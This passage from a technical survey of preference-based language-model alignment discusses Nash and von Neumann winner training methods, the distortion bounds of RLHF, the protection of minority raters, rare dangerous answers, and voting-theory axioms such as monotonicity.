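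It is harder to judge how much the answers really improved. GPT-4o wrote some of the training responses, rated all of them, was the opponent in the test and judged the result, so part of the gain may come from answers becoming more like GPT-4o's. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the training responses instead, the small Llama model gained 8.4 length-controlled points rather than 13.6. The smaller gain could mean that Llama 70B rates less accurately, or that GPT-4o as a judge favours models trained on its own ratings. Tsai and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also trained each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

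They then removed parts of the procedure one at a time, in a separate set of runs with the Llama model:

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No responses from GPT-4o | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's response won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
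| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Every part of the procedure matters by the length-controlled figures, but the variants' raw win rates are within about three points of the full procedure's. Against an older version of GPT-4, three of the four variants had a higher raw win rate than the full procedure. The full procedure produced the longest answers, so its advantage depends on a length correction that nobody has validated for answers this long. The last variant started from a different checkpoint, and its win rate was 9.9 points lower with length control and 3.5 points lower without it than that of a run from the same checkpoint. Changing the number of sampled responses from one to seven made little difference.

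Win-rate dominance concerns the raw win rate, because a rater's preference for a long answer still counts as a preference. The ablations give little evidence that the extra parts improve the raw win rate.

The practical version of DNO also loses much of what made the exact version suitable for cyclic preferences. Both versions give each response a single score. In the exact version, that score is the response's win rate against the current policy, so a response that did well against A may do badly once the policy has moved on to C. The practical version instead rates responses for relevance and correctness, and there is no particular reason for those ratings to change with the policy. It also trains as if the better response in each pair should win with near certainty. Under the exact formula, the target is at most 73%, because two win rates can differ by at most one, unless the scores are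 rescaled to bring it closer to certainty. The guarantee improves with the number of rounds and applies to the average policy, whereas Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds and evaluated single networks. They did not test whether the method handles cycles.

### Finding responses the model rarely gives

All these methods learn from responses that some model wrote, so if the response that would beat the current policy is very rare, training may never come across it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO, a standard method that repeatedly samples from the latest policy and updates it on the comparisons, can fail for this reason. They construct a problem on which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, INPO has at least a 90% chance of still being far from the equilibrium after more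 than a billion samples. This is a worst case, and INPO does well in practice with even smaller values of τ.

Nan and colleagues add a second policy, the explorer, to find responses that the existing data give little information about. It searches for places where the current policy and some alternative could still differ strongly, and its samples go into the next round of comparisons. An additional loss term keeps each new policy close to the last one. Together these changes remove the exponential dependence on 1/τ. The full method requires too much computation for language models, so they tested a simplified version called DENPO.

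Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with INPO and DENPO for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and each run was repeated three times. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, the average length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.6% to 45.8% with INPO's best setting and to 47.9% with DENPO's. The two-point gap is modest relative to the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 points. DENPO clearly tolerated large steps better. With the largest step size, INPO fell to 26.8%, below the starting model, while DENPO had its best result.

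The training comparisons in this experiment came from a reward model, which gives each response a single score. Preferences based on such scores cannot contain a cycle, so ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty would have had the same ideal solution. The results are therefore evidence about how well the algorithms optimise, not about the advantages of an unbeaten policy. Zhang and Ranganath had already found that how well an algorithm optimises matters more than the choice of objective.

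### Solving the game for one prompt at a time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. In Best-of-Nash, a method proposed in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, the model writes N candidate responses and a preference model compares every pair. Linear programming finds the von Neumann winner among the candidates, and the system draws its answer from that mixture. With 64 candidates, this takes 2,016 comparisons. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated self-play on the same table of comparisons. Its guarantee applies to the average policy, but that average is easy to use here because it is only a list of 64 probabilities.

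The paper proves that the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC, where ε is the typical error of the preference model and C measures how poorly the starting model covers the possible responses. Under the paper's definition, C equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a thousand and ε is 0.01, the bound is 30, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed one. A language model's rarest responses are extremely unlikely, so the bound is uninformative unless we restrict the opponent to reasonably common responses. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor using the same information.

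The experiments are more encouraging. They used 64 candidates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the answers with the datasets' reference answers.

| Dataset | One ordinary response | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
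| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, Best-of-Nash did almost as well as a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO on only the other two datasets. The method works with models that outsiders can use but not retrain, but it requires generating and comparing dozens of responses for every answer. The mixture is unbeaten only among the candidates the model wrote, according to the preference model.

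### Letting one policy answer second

In the game that defines the von Neumann winner, neither side sees the other's response. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) instead uses a game in which one policy, the Leader, answers first, and the other, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Economists call a game with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*.

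In the example with majorities of 60%, 70% and 80%, the Follower replies to B with A, to A with C and to C with B. Since the Follower always gives the best reply to the Leader's answer, the Leader gains nothing from varying that answer. Without a KL penalty, the Leader always answers B, because the majority that prefers another answer to B is the smallest of the three, at 60%.

Pásztor and colleagues see the main advantage of using a Leader and a Follower when a user can ask for another try. In the example about why the sky is blue, the von Neumann winner gives each of the three responses a third of the time, so a user with any of the three rankings has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite within three independent tries. A Leader followed by two rounds of the Follower goes through all three responses, so every user sees their favourite.

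One network can play both Leader and Follower. As the Follower, it receives the first answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in this way for 1,000 steps and compared it with models trained by Nash-MD and by RLHF, again using a preference model as the rater. The Leader and the Nash-MD model were evenly matched, at 50.3% to 49.7%. The Follower's revised answers beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time and the Nash-MD model's 59.4% of the time, though producing them requires generating twice as much text. A second attempt alone did not explain the gain, since the Nash-MD model's revisions of its own answers were preferred only 49.3% of the time.

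At a larger scale the results were mixed, as the Follower had a higher win rate than the Leader but followed exact instructions less reliably. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.8% to 35.0% as Leader and 44.6% as Follower. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the Leader's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.7%. The untrained model scored 59.9% in the Follower role, and training raised this to 61.9%. As with SPO, the algorithm's convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

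### Testing for an unbeaten policy, and use in practice

The Stackelberg experiment also shows how far a trained model can be from the target. Writing an answer and then revising it is a policy, and it beat the Nash-MD model 59.4% of the time without seeing that model's answers. The Nash-MD model's lowest win rate was therefore at most 40.6% under the experiment's preference model. Part of the reason may be that Pásztor and colleagues chose the settings that gave it the highest win rate against one fixed opponent, the starting model.

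To test whether a trained model is unbeaten, researchers could freeze it and train an opponent solely to beat it. If the opponent won 60% of comparisons, that would show the model can be beaten. Failing to find such an opponent would not prove that the model is unbeaten, because the search may have been too weak or may have missed rare responses. The experiments above instead report win rates against reference answers, GPT-4 models or a few rival models.

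It is also unclear whether developers of leading models train them this way. Most of the researchers behind Nash-MD worked at Google DeepMind, but they describe their summarisation experiment as a proof of concept, and it is not evidence that Google uses the method in its products. Tsai and colleagues work at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, and tested DNO on other companies' open models. DNO's practical version is close to repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses, so a developer could follow much the same procedure without aiming for a von Neumann winner.

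## Strength of preference, minorities and rare disasters

A comparison records which of two responses a rater prefers, but not by how much. A policy could therefore reach the target exactly and still serve its users badly. In this example, two groups of users value two responses on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Share of users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
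| Average | 0.35 | 0.68 |

If every user picks the response they like better, A wins 60% of comparisons and the von Neumann winner always gives A, but B is worth almost twice as much to the average user. If the policy switched to B, the 60% would lose very little and the 40% would gain a great deal. This objection also applies to ordinary training on comparisons. RLHF without a KL penalty would choose A as well, because with only two responses the one that wins more often gets the higher reward.

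Real users are less reliable than this. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers B will hardly ever pick A. Suppose each user follows a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values, u(A) and u(B):

$$\Pr(\text{the user picks A}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))\big).$$

The steepness β (unrelated to the mixing weight β in Nash-MD) sets how reliably users pick what they prefer. At β = 5, the 60% pick A only 56% of the time and the 40% pick B 99% of the time. A then wins about 34% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner gives B. At β = 50, the 60% pick A 92% of the time and A wins about 55% of comparisons. The result flips from B to A at a β of about 32. Noise can therefore make win rates reflect how strong preferences are, because the votes of people with weak preferences partly cancel out.

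### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far this helps. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that all users share the same β, but users may otherwise differ in any way. Write U(π) for the average value that users get from policy π. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio

$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})},$$

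given an unlimited number of comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average value that some policy would have given them.

Voting theorists have used this measure since 2006, mostly for voters who never make mistakes. With such voters, the distortion of even the best randomised rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of alternatives. A language model has so many possible responses that a guarantee of that kind would be worthless. Gölz and colleagues show that when comparisons are noisy, distortion can be kept below a limit that depends only on β.

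If each user makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 50, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons don't show which response is best. With β = 5, for example, one special response could be worth 1 to 2.5% of users and 0 to everyone else, while each of the other responses is worth 0 to the 2.5% and 0.01 to everyone else. The 2.5% almost always vote for the special response, the rest vote against it slightly more often than not, and every pair of responses ends in an even split. The special response has about 2.5 times the average value of any other, but the data would look the same whichever response was special, so a method can only guess which one it is.

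Comparisons lose information about strength of preference because the logistic curve flattens. An enthusiast's preference is a hundred times as strong as anyone else's, but the probability that they vote for the response they prefer can't exceed 1. If the curve were a straight line, the preference probability would depend only on the difference in average value, and comparisons would identify the best response. Halpern and colleagues note that for any other curve, two populations can produce identical comparisons and still differ in average value, even when there are only two responses.

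The von Neumann winner attains the bound, and the proof is short. The curve is steepest where two values are equal and flatter further out, so for any values u and v between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u \;-\; \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

Averaging over users and responses turns the left side into the win rate minus one half, and the values on the right into average values. Now let the von Neumann winner π* play against the policy π with the highest average value. Its win rate is at least one half, so

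$$0 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(\pi^*) \;-\; \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi).$$

Rearranging gives the upper bound on U(π)/U(π*) stated above. The proof uses win-rate dominance directly. No policy beats π*, so the policy that is best for users on average doesn't beat it either, even though nobody knows which policy that is. The result still holds when the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the starting model, provided it is compared with the best policy within the same limit.

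### How RLHF compares

Without a KL constraint, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is worse than the von Neumann winner's at every β. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the optimum. At any β, it is at most the square of the optimal bound. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution as RLHF and therefore the same distortion.

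With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. A version of the construction that shows this has β = 10 and three responses. Nearly all users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two in 10,000 value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Almost all of the comparisons in the training data involve c. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a about 2.2 times, because of the few users who prefer b. The reward for b is therefore higher than for a. The starting model almost never gives c, and the constraint is too tight to change that, so RLHF can only favor a or b. It favors b, although the average value of a is 500 times higher. A method that compared a with b directly would show that a gets 73% of the votes.

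The example needs an extreme mismatch between the starting model and the comparison data. The model gives a and b about half the time each, but each must make up less than about one in 20,000 of the responses in the data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove that the exponential growth comes from this mismatch. They study a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its distortion in a representative range of KL penalties grows in proportion to β times a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the starting model and in the comparison data. If the comparisons come from the starting model, the distortion is within a constant factor of the optimum.

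Developers usually collect comparisons on the starting model's own responses, at least in the first round, so the exponential result has little bearing on ordinary practice. A mismatch is more likely when they reuse comparisons from an older model or choose which pairs to show. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise the same concern about LMArena's leaderboard, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

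### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem shows that, given one anonymous comparison per user, no method has a better worst case than the von Neumann winner. It does not show that the von Neumann winner has a higher average value than RLHF's choice for any particular population. In the opening example, both methods choose A at β = 50, and users get about half of the available value.

The guarantee depends on β. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of about 4.6, which means users pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The distortion is then at most 2.34, which they call quite reasonable. But the 1% is an assumption, and if users made that mistake only once in a million comparisons, β would be about 14 and the limit on distortion about 7.

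Under the theorem, all noise counts as weak preference, but some of it is carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme in *PluriHarms*, a set of harm ratings in which the same people judged several items on each theme. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad raters to remove. If careful people make up most of one side, their votes look like strong preferences. In the opening example, if the 60% had a steepness of 50 and the 40% had a steepness of 5, A would win 56% of comparisons, even though the minority's preference is 18 times as strong.

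The distribution of value among users also matters, as well as the average. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worse-off would choose the first response.

### When a minority disagrees

When people split 51/49, as they did over formal and informal replies in the earlier example, the von Neumann winner always gives the response the majority prefers. If two percent of people changed their minds, it would always give the other response. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't make the policy mix its responses.

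Even when the policy mixes responses, as it does when preferences form a cycle, the proportions need not match how raters are divided. Suppose 45% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 80%, and C beats A with 55%.

| Response | Raters who rank it first | Von Neumann winner | Lowest preference probability |
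|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 60% | 0.45 |
| B | 35% | 10% | 0.35 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.20 |

B is the favourite of more than a third of raters, but the policy gives it only a tenth of the time. C has fewer supporters and appears three times as often.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different target, *population-proportional alignment*. A policy must give each response with a probability at least α times the share of raters who rank it first, where α = 1 means exact proportionality. Picking a rater at random and giving their favourite would achieve this, but the share who rank each response first can't be calculated from pairwise preference probabilities. It can be given an upper limit, because everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival. The share therefore can't exceed the response's lowest preference probability, shown in the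 last column of the table. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. This gives exactly 45%, 35% and 20% in the example, and 51% and 49% with a 51/49 split.

In general, the method guarantees that α is at least one divided by the sum of the limits. This guarantee can be very weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise preference probabilities can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. They also prove that no method can both be proportional and always choose the Condorcet winner, and they offer a version of the method that can be adjusted from one property to the other.

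They tested the proportional method on the rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. RLHF and a method aiming at the von Neumann winner won 78% and 77% of comparisons with a random recommendation, but some raters' favourite film never appeared, so α was zero. The proportional method won only 60%, but its α was 0.49. They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated preferences about ten colours. The proportional method won 62% of comparisons with the untrained model and had an α of 0.09, while direct preference optimisation won 86% and had an α of almost zero. The differences were much smaller on a larger set of ordinary instructions. Where raters disagreed about expertise, α was 0.14 for the proportional method and 0.13 for direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons in that test and classified the responses, which added noise. None of the language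 model tests included a method aiming at the von Neumann winner.

Proportionality also ignores strength of preference. In the opening example, if users always pick what they like better, the rule gives A 60% of the time, for an average value of 0.48. That is better than always giving A and worse than always giving B. More seriously, the rule protects every minority, whatever it wants. If 1% of raters prefer an abusive reply, users get one about 1% of the time.

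Raters may want a minority to get its preferred answer some of the time, but they can't express this by choosing between two responses. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that priorities such as proportionality and equal treatment are global, since what they require in one case depends on what happens in others. A rater in the 51% who thinks the other side should sometimes get its way still has to vote for A each time. The paper also finds that letting people report that they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want.

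### Improvement for every rater

Another rival target requires that training leave nobody worse off. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, look for a policy that stochastically dominates the starting policy from each rater's point of view, so that no rater's expected reward falls, however strong or weak the preferences behind their ranking. The rule is to move probability from one response to another only if every rater ranks the second at least as high as the first. It needs no information about strength of preference because it never weighs one rater's loss against another's gain.

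Their experiment used a simulated robot moving from one point to another, with two artificial raters. Both preferred short routes, but only one also preferred routes that avoided certain grey areas. The researchers measured each rater's gain over the starting policy in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

| Method | Gain for rater 1 | Gain for rater 2 | Gain on an equal mixture of both rewards |
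|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a weighted sum of both true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-play on preferences | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only stochastic dominance helped both raters, but self-play achieved a much larger gain on the mixture. The self-play policy beat the starting policy 97% of the time according to the first rater and 41% according to the second. Pooling the two gives a win rate of 69%, which hides the second rater's loss.

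The weakness of this target is that it depends on the starting policy. In the opening example, users disagree about A and B, so the rule allows no change. If the starting model gave A 90% of the time, the trained model would too. With thousands of raters, everyone may agree on only a few pairs of responses. The method is therefore better at preventing harm to a minority than at correcting a starting model that already neglects one.

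### Different policies for different groups

The conflict between majority and minority partly disappears if the model can respond differently to different users. If half of all users value only A and the other half only B, any policy that treats them alike gives an average value of one half, but a model that responds according to each user's type can give everyone their favourite. The limits on distortion above do not cover this case, because they compare policies that treat all users alike.

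Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a guarantee for the whole population does not carry over to the groups within it. Their method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns a policy that depends on a user's memberships. No fixed policy should beat this policy by more than a small statistical error, on average, among the members of any listed group. The learned policy has one mixture of responses for each group and answers a user by combining the mixtures for that user's groups. With enough data, the limit on distortion for every listed group is the same as the one the von Neumann winner achieves for the population.

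The researchers tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Each learner was trained on one comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure the value of the coffees it served. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.28 for the von Neumann approach, 1.08 for the group method and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Training towards an unbeaten policy raised average value for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The comparisons in this test followed the ratings without noise, a case that the theory's guarantees don't cover. With noise at β = 4, the results for the von Neumann approach and the group method were similar, at 1.27 and 1.09.

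The method works only if users' groups are known both in training and in use, and it protects only the groups on the list. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, so other groups might show a smaller benefit. Halpern and colleagues worry more generally that personalisation can narrow the range of information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

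### Asking each rater more

With only one comparison per rater, a developer cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split between two passionate camps, since both produce an even vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater under mild conditions. The developer could then optimise for average value, the worst-off, or any other combination of individual values. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can achieve much the same. The time a rater takes to decide may also help, since people tend to take longer over close calls.

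In the population behind the lower bound, each response wins half of its votes, so single votes can't distinguish the responses. But if each rater compares the special response with two others, the enthusiasts vote for it both times. If each rater's two choices are otherwise independent, the special response wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time, while any other response wins both 25% of the time. This difference identifies the response with the highest average value, though detecting it reliably for one response would take around 19,000 raters.

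The von Neumann winner can't use this information, because it depends only on pairwise preference probabilities. Gölz and colleagues prove that with two or more comparisons per user, their lower bound still applies to any method that gives a response at most 1/M of the time if that response loses to every other. RLHF and the von Neumann winner meet this condition. To choose the special response in their example, a method may have to give an answer that loses narrowly to all the others, which win-rate dominance forbids.

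Developers could also ask labellers how strongly they prefer a response. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asked labellers how much they would be willing to pay for the better response. Rewards estimated from these labels had a 56% lower mean squared error than rewards estimated from plain choices with the Bradley–Terry model. The labels also had thinner tails than the Bradley–Terry model implies. Labels from different people are hard to combine, however, because people may use the scale differently. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time. Annotators agreed more on comparisons than on scores.

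Strength of preference may matter less when the aim is to rank whole models. For *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators said whether one response was "slightly" or "much" better than another. The developers merged the two labels after finding that keeping them separate in the win rate did not change the order of the models. But averaging over hundreds of prompts could hide large differences on a few of them.

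### Rare dangerous answers

Imagine a policy that beats its rival 60% of the time but gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000. Even if raters reject that answer every time, its win rate is

$$0.9999 \times 0.6 + 0.0001 \times 0 \approx 59.99\%.$$

A policy that gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations would give about a hundred over a million conversations. A test with 1,000 prompts would have less than a one in ten chance of producing one, and detecting the drop in the win rate would take more than 250 million votes. A dangerous answer lowers the win rate no more than an answer with an unwanted adjective does, because each can lose only one comparison.

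In theory, an unbeaten policy would not behave like this if any policy were allowed and raters recognised the danger. A copy of the policy that gave a safe answer to that one prompt in 10,000 would beat it with 50.005% of the votes. But nobody could measure such a narrow defeat, and no current training method comes that close to the target. A developer who accepted a duality gap of 0.01 would be accepting errors a hundred times larger. And if a small network could avoid the dangerous answers only by becoming slightly worse on other prompts, the dangerous version might be the von Neumann winner among networks of that size.

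The KL penalty can also prevent training from removing a dangerous answer. Suppose the starting model gives such an answer 1% of the time, the answer always loses, and all other responses are equally good. In the regularised game, its win rate is about 0.5 below theirs, so training multiplies its odds by exp(−0.5/τ). It still appears about once in 15,000 responses with τ = 0.1, but effectively disappears with τ = 0.008. A reward model can remove it at either setting by giving it an extremely low score, provided that the comparison data contain similar answers.

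Distortion does not help here, because it is a ratio of values on a scale from 0 to 1. If a disaster is worth 0 and a perfect answer 1, then a policy that is perfect apart from one disaster in 10,000 prompts has an average value of 0.9999. Its distortion is at most 1.0001, which looks excellent. A better estimate of the average would not address the concerns of people who regard the disaster as intolerable, because their objection is not to the loss of 0.0001.

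### Better than the alternatives, but good enough?

Pairwise comparisons show which of two responses raters prefer, but not how good either one is. If every response to a medical question became equally more harmful, raters might make the same choices, in which case the von Neumann winner would stay the same. In the Bradley–Terry model, lowering every score by the same amount leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences in score. So a policy that no alternative beats may still be bad if all the alternatives are bad.

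A developer can supply the missing reference point by including an option of known quality, such as a plain refusal. If raters prefer the refusal to everything the model writes, the model should not answer. The developer can also ask raters for absolute judgments alongside comparisons. The annotators for *Command A* scored each response from 1 for flawed to 5 for perfect before choosing between them. With such scores, a developer can see when a 60% win rate came from pairs in which both responses were poor, even if people use the scale differently.

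The most natural way to handle rare disasters is to keep safety out of the comparison. The developer first excludes every policy whose rate of dangerous answers exceeds a limit, then looks for the von Neumann winner among the rest. If two policies respect a limit on the average rate, any mixture of them does too, so the minimax theorem still applies and an unbeaten policy exists. Gölz and colleagues note that their proof requires only a closed set that contains all its mixtures, so their bound on distortion also holds, relative to the best policy that the constraint allows. The developer could add a minimum standard for each group of users in the same way.

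Applying the constraint requires evidence that comparisons can't provide. Someone has to decide which answers count as dangerous and how rare they must be. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, testers would need about 30,000 random prompts, so it would be better to search for the prompts most likely to cause it. The constrained policy is also unbeaten only among policies that meet the constraint. If most raters like having their risky requests answered in full, an unconstrained policy could win more than half of its comparisons with the safer one.

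## How the target responds when votes, voters or candidates change

The von Neumann winner depends on how raters vote, which raters take part and which responses they compare. Voting theorists judge a rule partly by how its result changes when one of these does, and they state each requirement as an *axiom*. Brandl and colleagues proved that choosing the von Neumann winner, also called the maximal lottery, is the only rule that satisfies a certain pair of axioms. Some researchers see this as a reason to train language models towards it.

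### Two axioms that only this target satisfies

The first axiom, *population-consistency*, requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together choose it too. For example, if a developer collects votes in Brazil and India and finds that the same policy is unbeaten in each country, that policy must also be unbeaten on the pooled votes. The von Neumann winner meets this requirement because its pooled win rate against any opponent is an average of its win rates in the two groups, which are both at least one half. For a mixed policy, this reasoning assumes that each country's share of the votes is the same for every pair of responses.

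The second axiom, *composition-consistency*, concerns similar responses. Responses are *clones* if no voter ranks any other response between them. Clones need not be equally good. Adding clones of one response must not change the probability of any other response, and the clones must divide their total probability in the same proportions as if they were the only responses available. In the earlier example about why the sky is blue, the target gives a sentence, a paragraph and a full page a third of the time each. Suppose the model could also give the paragraph with a typing error, and every rater ranks this version just below the original. The sentence, the page and the original paragraph each keep their third, and the version with the error never appears.

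Brandl and colleagues give a practical reason for both axioms. Without them, whoever organises a vote could change the result by splitting up the voters or adding variants of an option. They show that no rule without lotteries satisfies both axioms, even if it can declare ties. Borda's rule and the rule that picks a random voter's favourite both satisfy population-consistency but not composition-consistency, although the random-voter rule does keep clones from affecting other responses. Cubing each majority's margin before solving the game preserves composition-consistency but breaks population-consistency, which is another reason to use the plain win rate as the payoff.

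The original proof described the electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove the result for a finite number of voters. Both versions need some background conditions, such as that a single voter who prefers one of two options must not be certain to get the other. Both also assume infinitely many possible responses. Brandl and Brandt show that when there are only finitely many, as for a language model, other rules can satisfy both axioms, but the lotteries these rules choose are still approximately maximal.

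### When more support lowers a response's probability

The two axioms don't include monotonicity, a requirement that many people would put first. A rule is *monotonic* if a response never becomes less likely because a voter moves it up in their ranking. The von Neumann winner violates this requirement, which Kim and colleagues, who proposed the proportional target described above, list among the fundamental axioms of voting theory.

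Take the cycle in which A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B leads C by 20 points above an even split, C leads A by 30 and A leads B by 10, which gives the familiar mixture of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Now let some raters switch from B to A, and leave the other two contests alone:

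| A's support against B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 70% | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| 80% | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 100% | 1/5 | 3/10 | 1/2 |

A's share of the policy falls from 33% to 29% when its support against B rises to 70%, and to 20% when everyone prefers it to B. The extra votes for A weaken B, which beats C. C's share therefore rises, and C beats A. At 70%, an opponent that always answers A would beat the old mixture 55% of the time, so the policy has to answer C more often.

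No single group of raters with consistent rankings could produce these percentages, because they add up to more than 200% and each ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities. But consistent raters can produce the same failure with different percentages. Suppose 35% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, 20% rank them C, A, B, and the other 10% rank them B, A, C. The target returns A 75% of the time. If the 10% group moves A from second place to first, A's probability drops to 60%.

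Raters could exploit this. If the last group really preferred A to B, pretending otherwise would get it A more often and C, its least favourite, less often. Brandl and colleagues note that a voter cannot gain by pretending in this way when there is a Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, monotonicity cannot fail in that case either. If A is the Condorcet winner, it remains so with more support, and if another response is, A's probability is already zero and cannot fall.

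### Monotonicity under a KL penalty

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) studies the training targets that developers use in practice, which include a pull towards the starting model. It treats a training method as a voting rule that takes the starting model's probabilities and a set of ballots, and returns new probabilities. This ignores how a network generalises from one response to another, so any failure must come from how the method combines votes.

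A proof shows that NLHF, which trains towards the equilibrium of the regularised game, is monotonic for all ballots and starting models exactly when τ is at least 3/8. If every rater ranks all the responses, a τ of 1/8 is enough. Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 in their experiments and reported results for 0.008.

At these levels of τ, training would have little effect. Two responses' win rates can differ by at most one, so with τ = 3/8 training can change their relative odds by a factor of at most exp(8/3), or about 14. In the earlier egg-boiling example, 80% of raters prefer the short answer, and the starting model gives it 10% of the time. NLHF would raise that 10% to only 20% with τ = 3/8, and to 55% with τ = 1/8.

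Below the thresholds, monotonicity can fail even without a cycle. In an example based on their proof, 90% of raters rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 10% rank them in the order Y, X, Z. The starting model almost always gives Z. It gives Y about once in 2,700 responses and X about once in 49,000. With τ = 0.05, NLHF gives X 45%, Y 10% and Z 45% of the time. If the 10% move X to the top, every rater ranks X first, yet X falls to 42% and Z rises to 52%.

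This happens because Y loses to X but beats Z, so X's win rate exceeds Z's by more when the opponent sometimes answers Y. Once Y becomes rarer, that gap shrinks from 0.54 to 0.53. Because τ is so small, this change cuts the odds of X against Z by about 18%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't have this problem. Holliday and colleagues prove that it is monotonic whatever the weight of its KL penalty.

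### Adding a rater

NLHF and DPO also violate two other axioms at every τ. *Positive involvement* requires that adding a voter who ranks a response first does not make that response less likely, and *negative involvement* requires that adding a voter who ranks a response last does not make it more likely.

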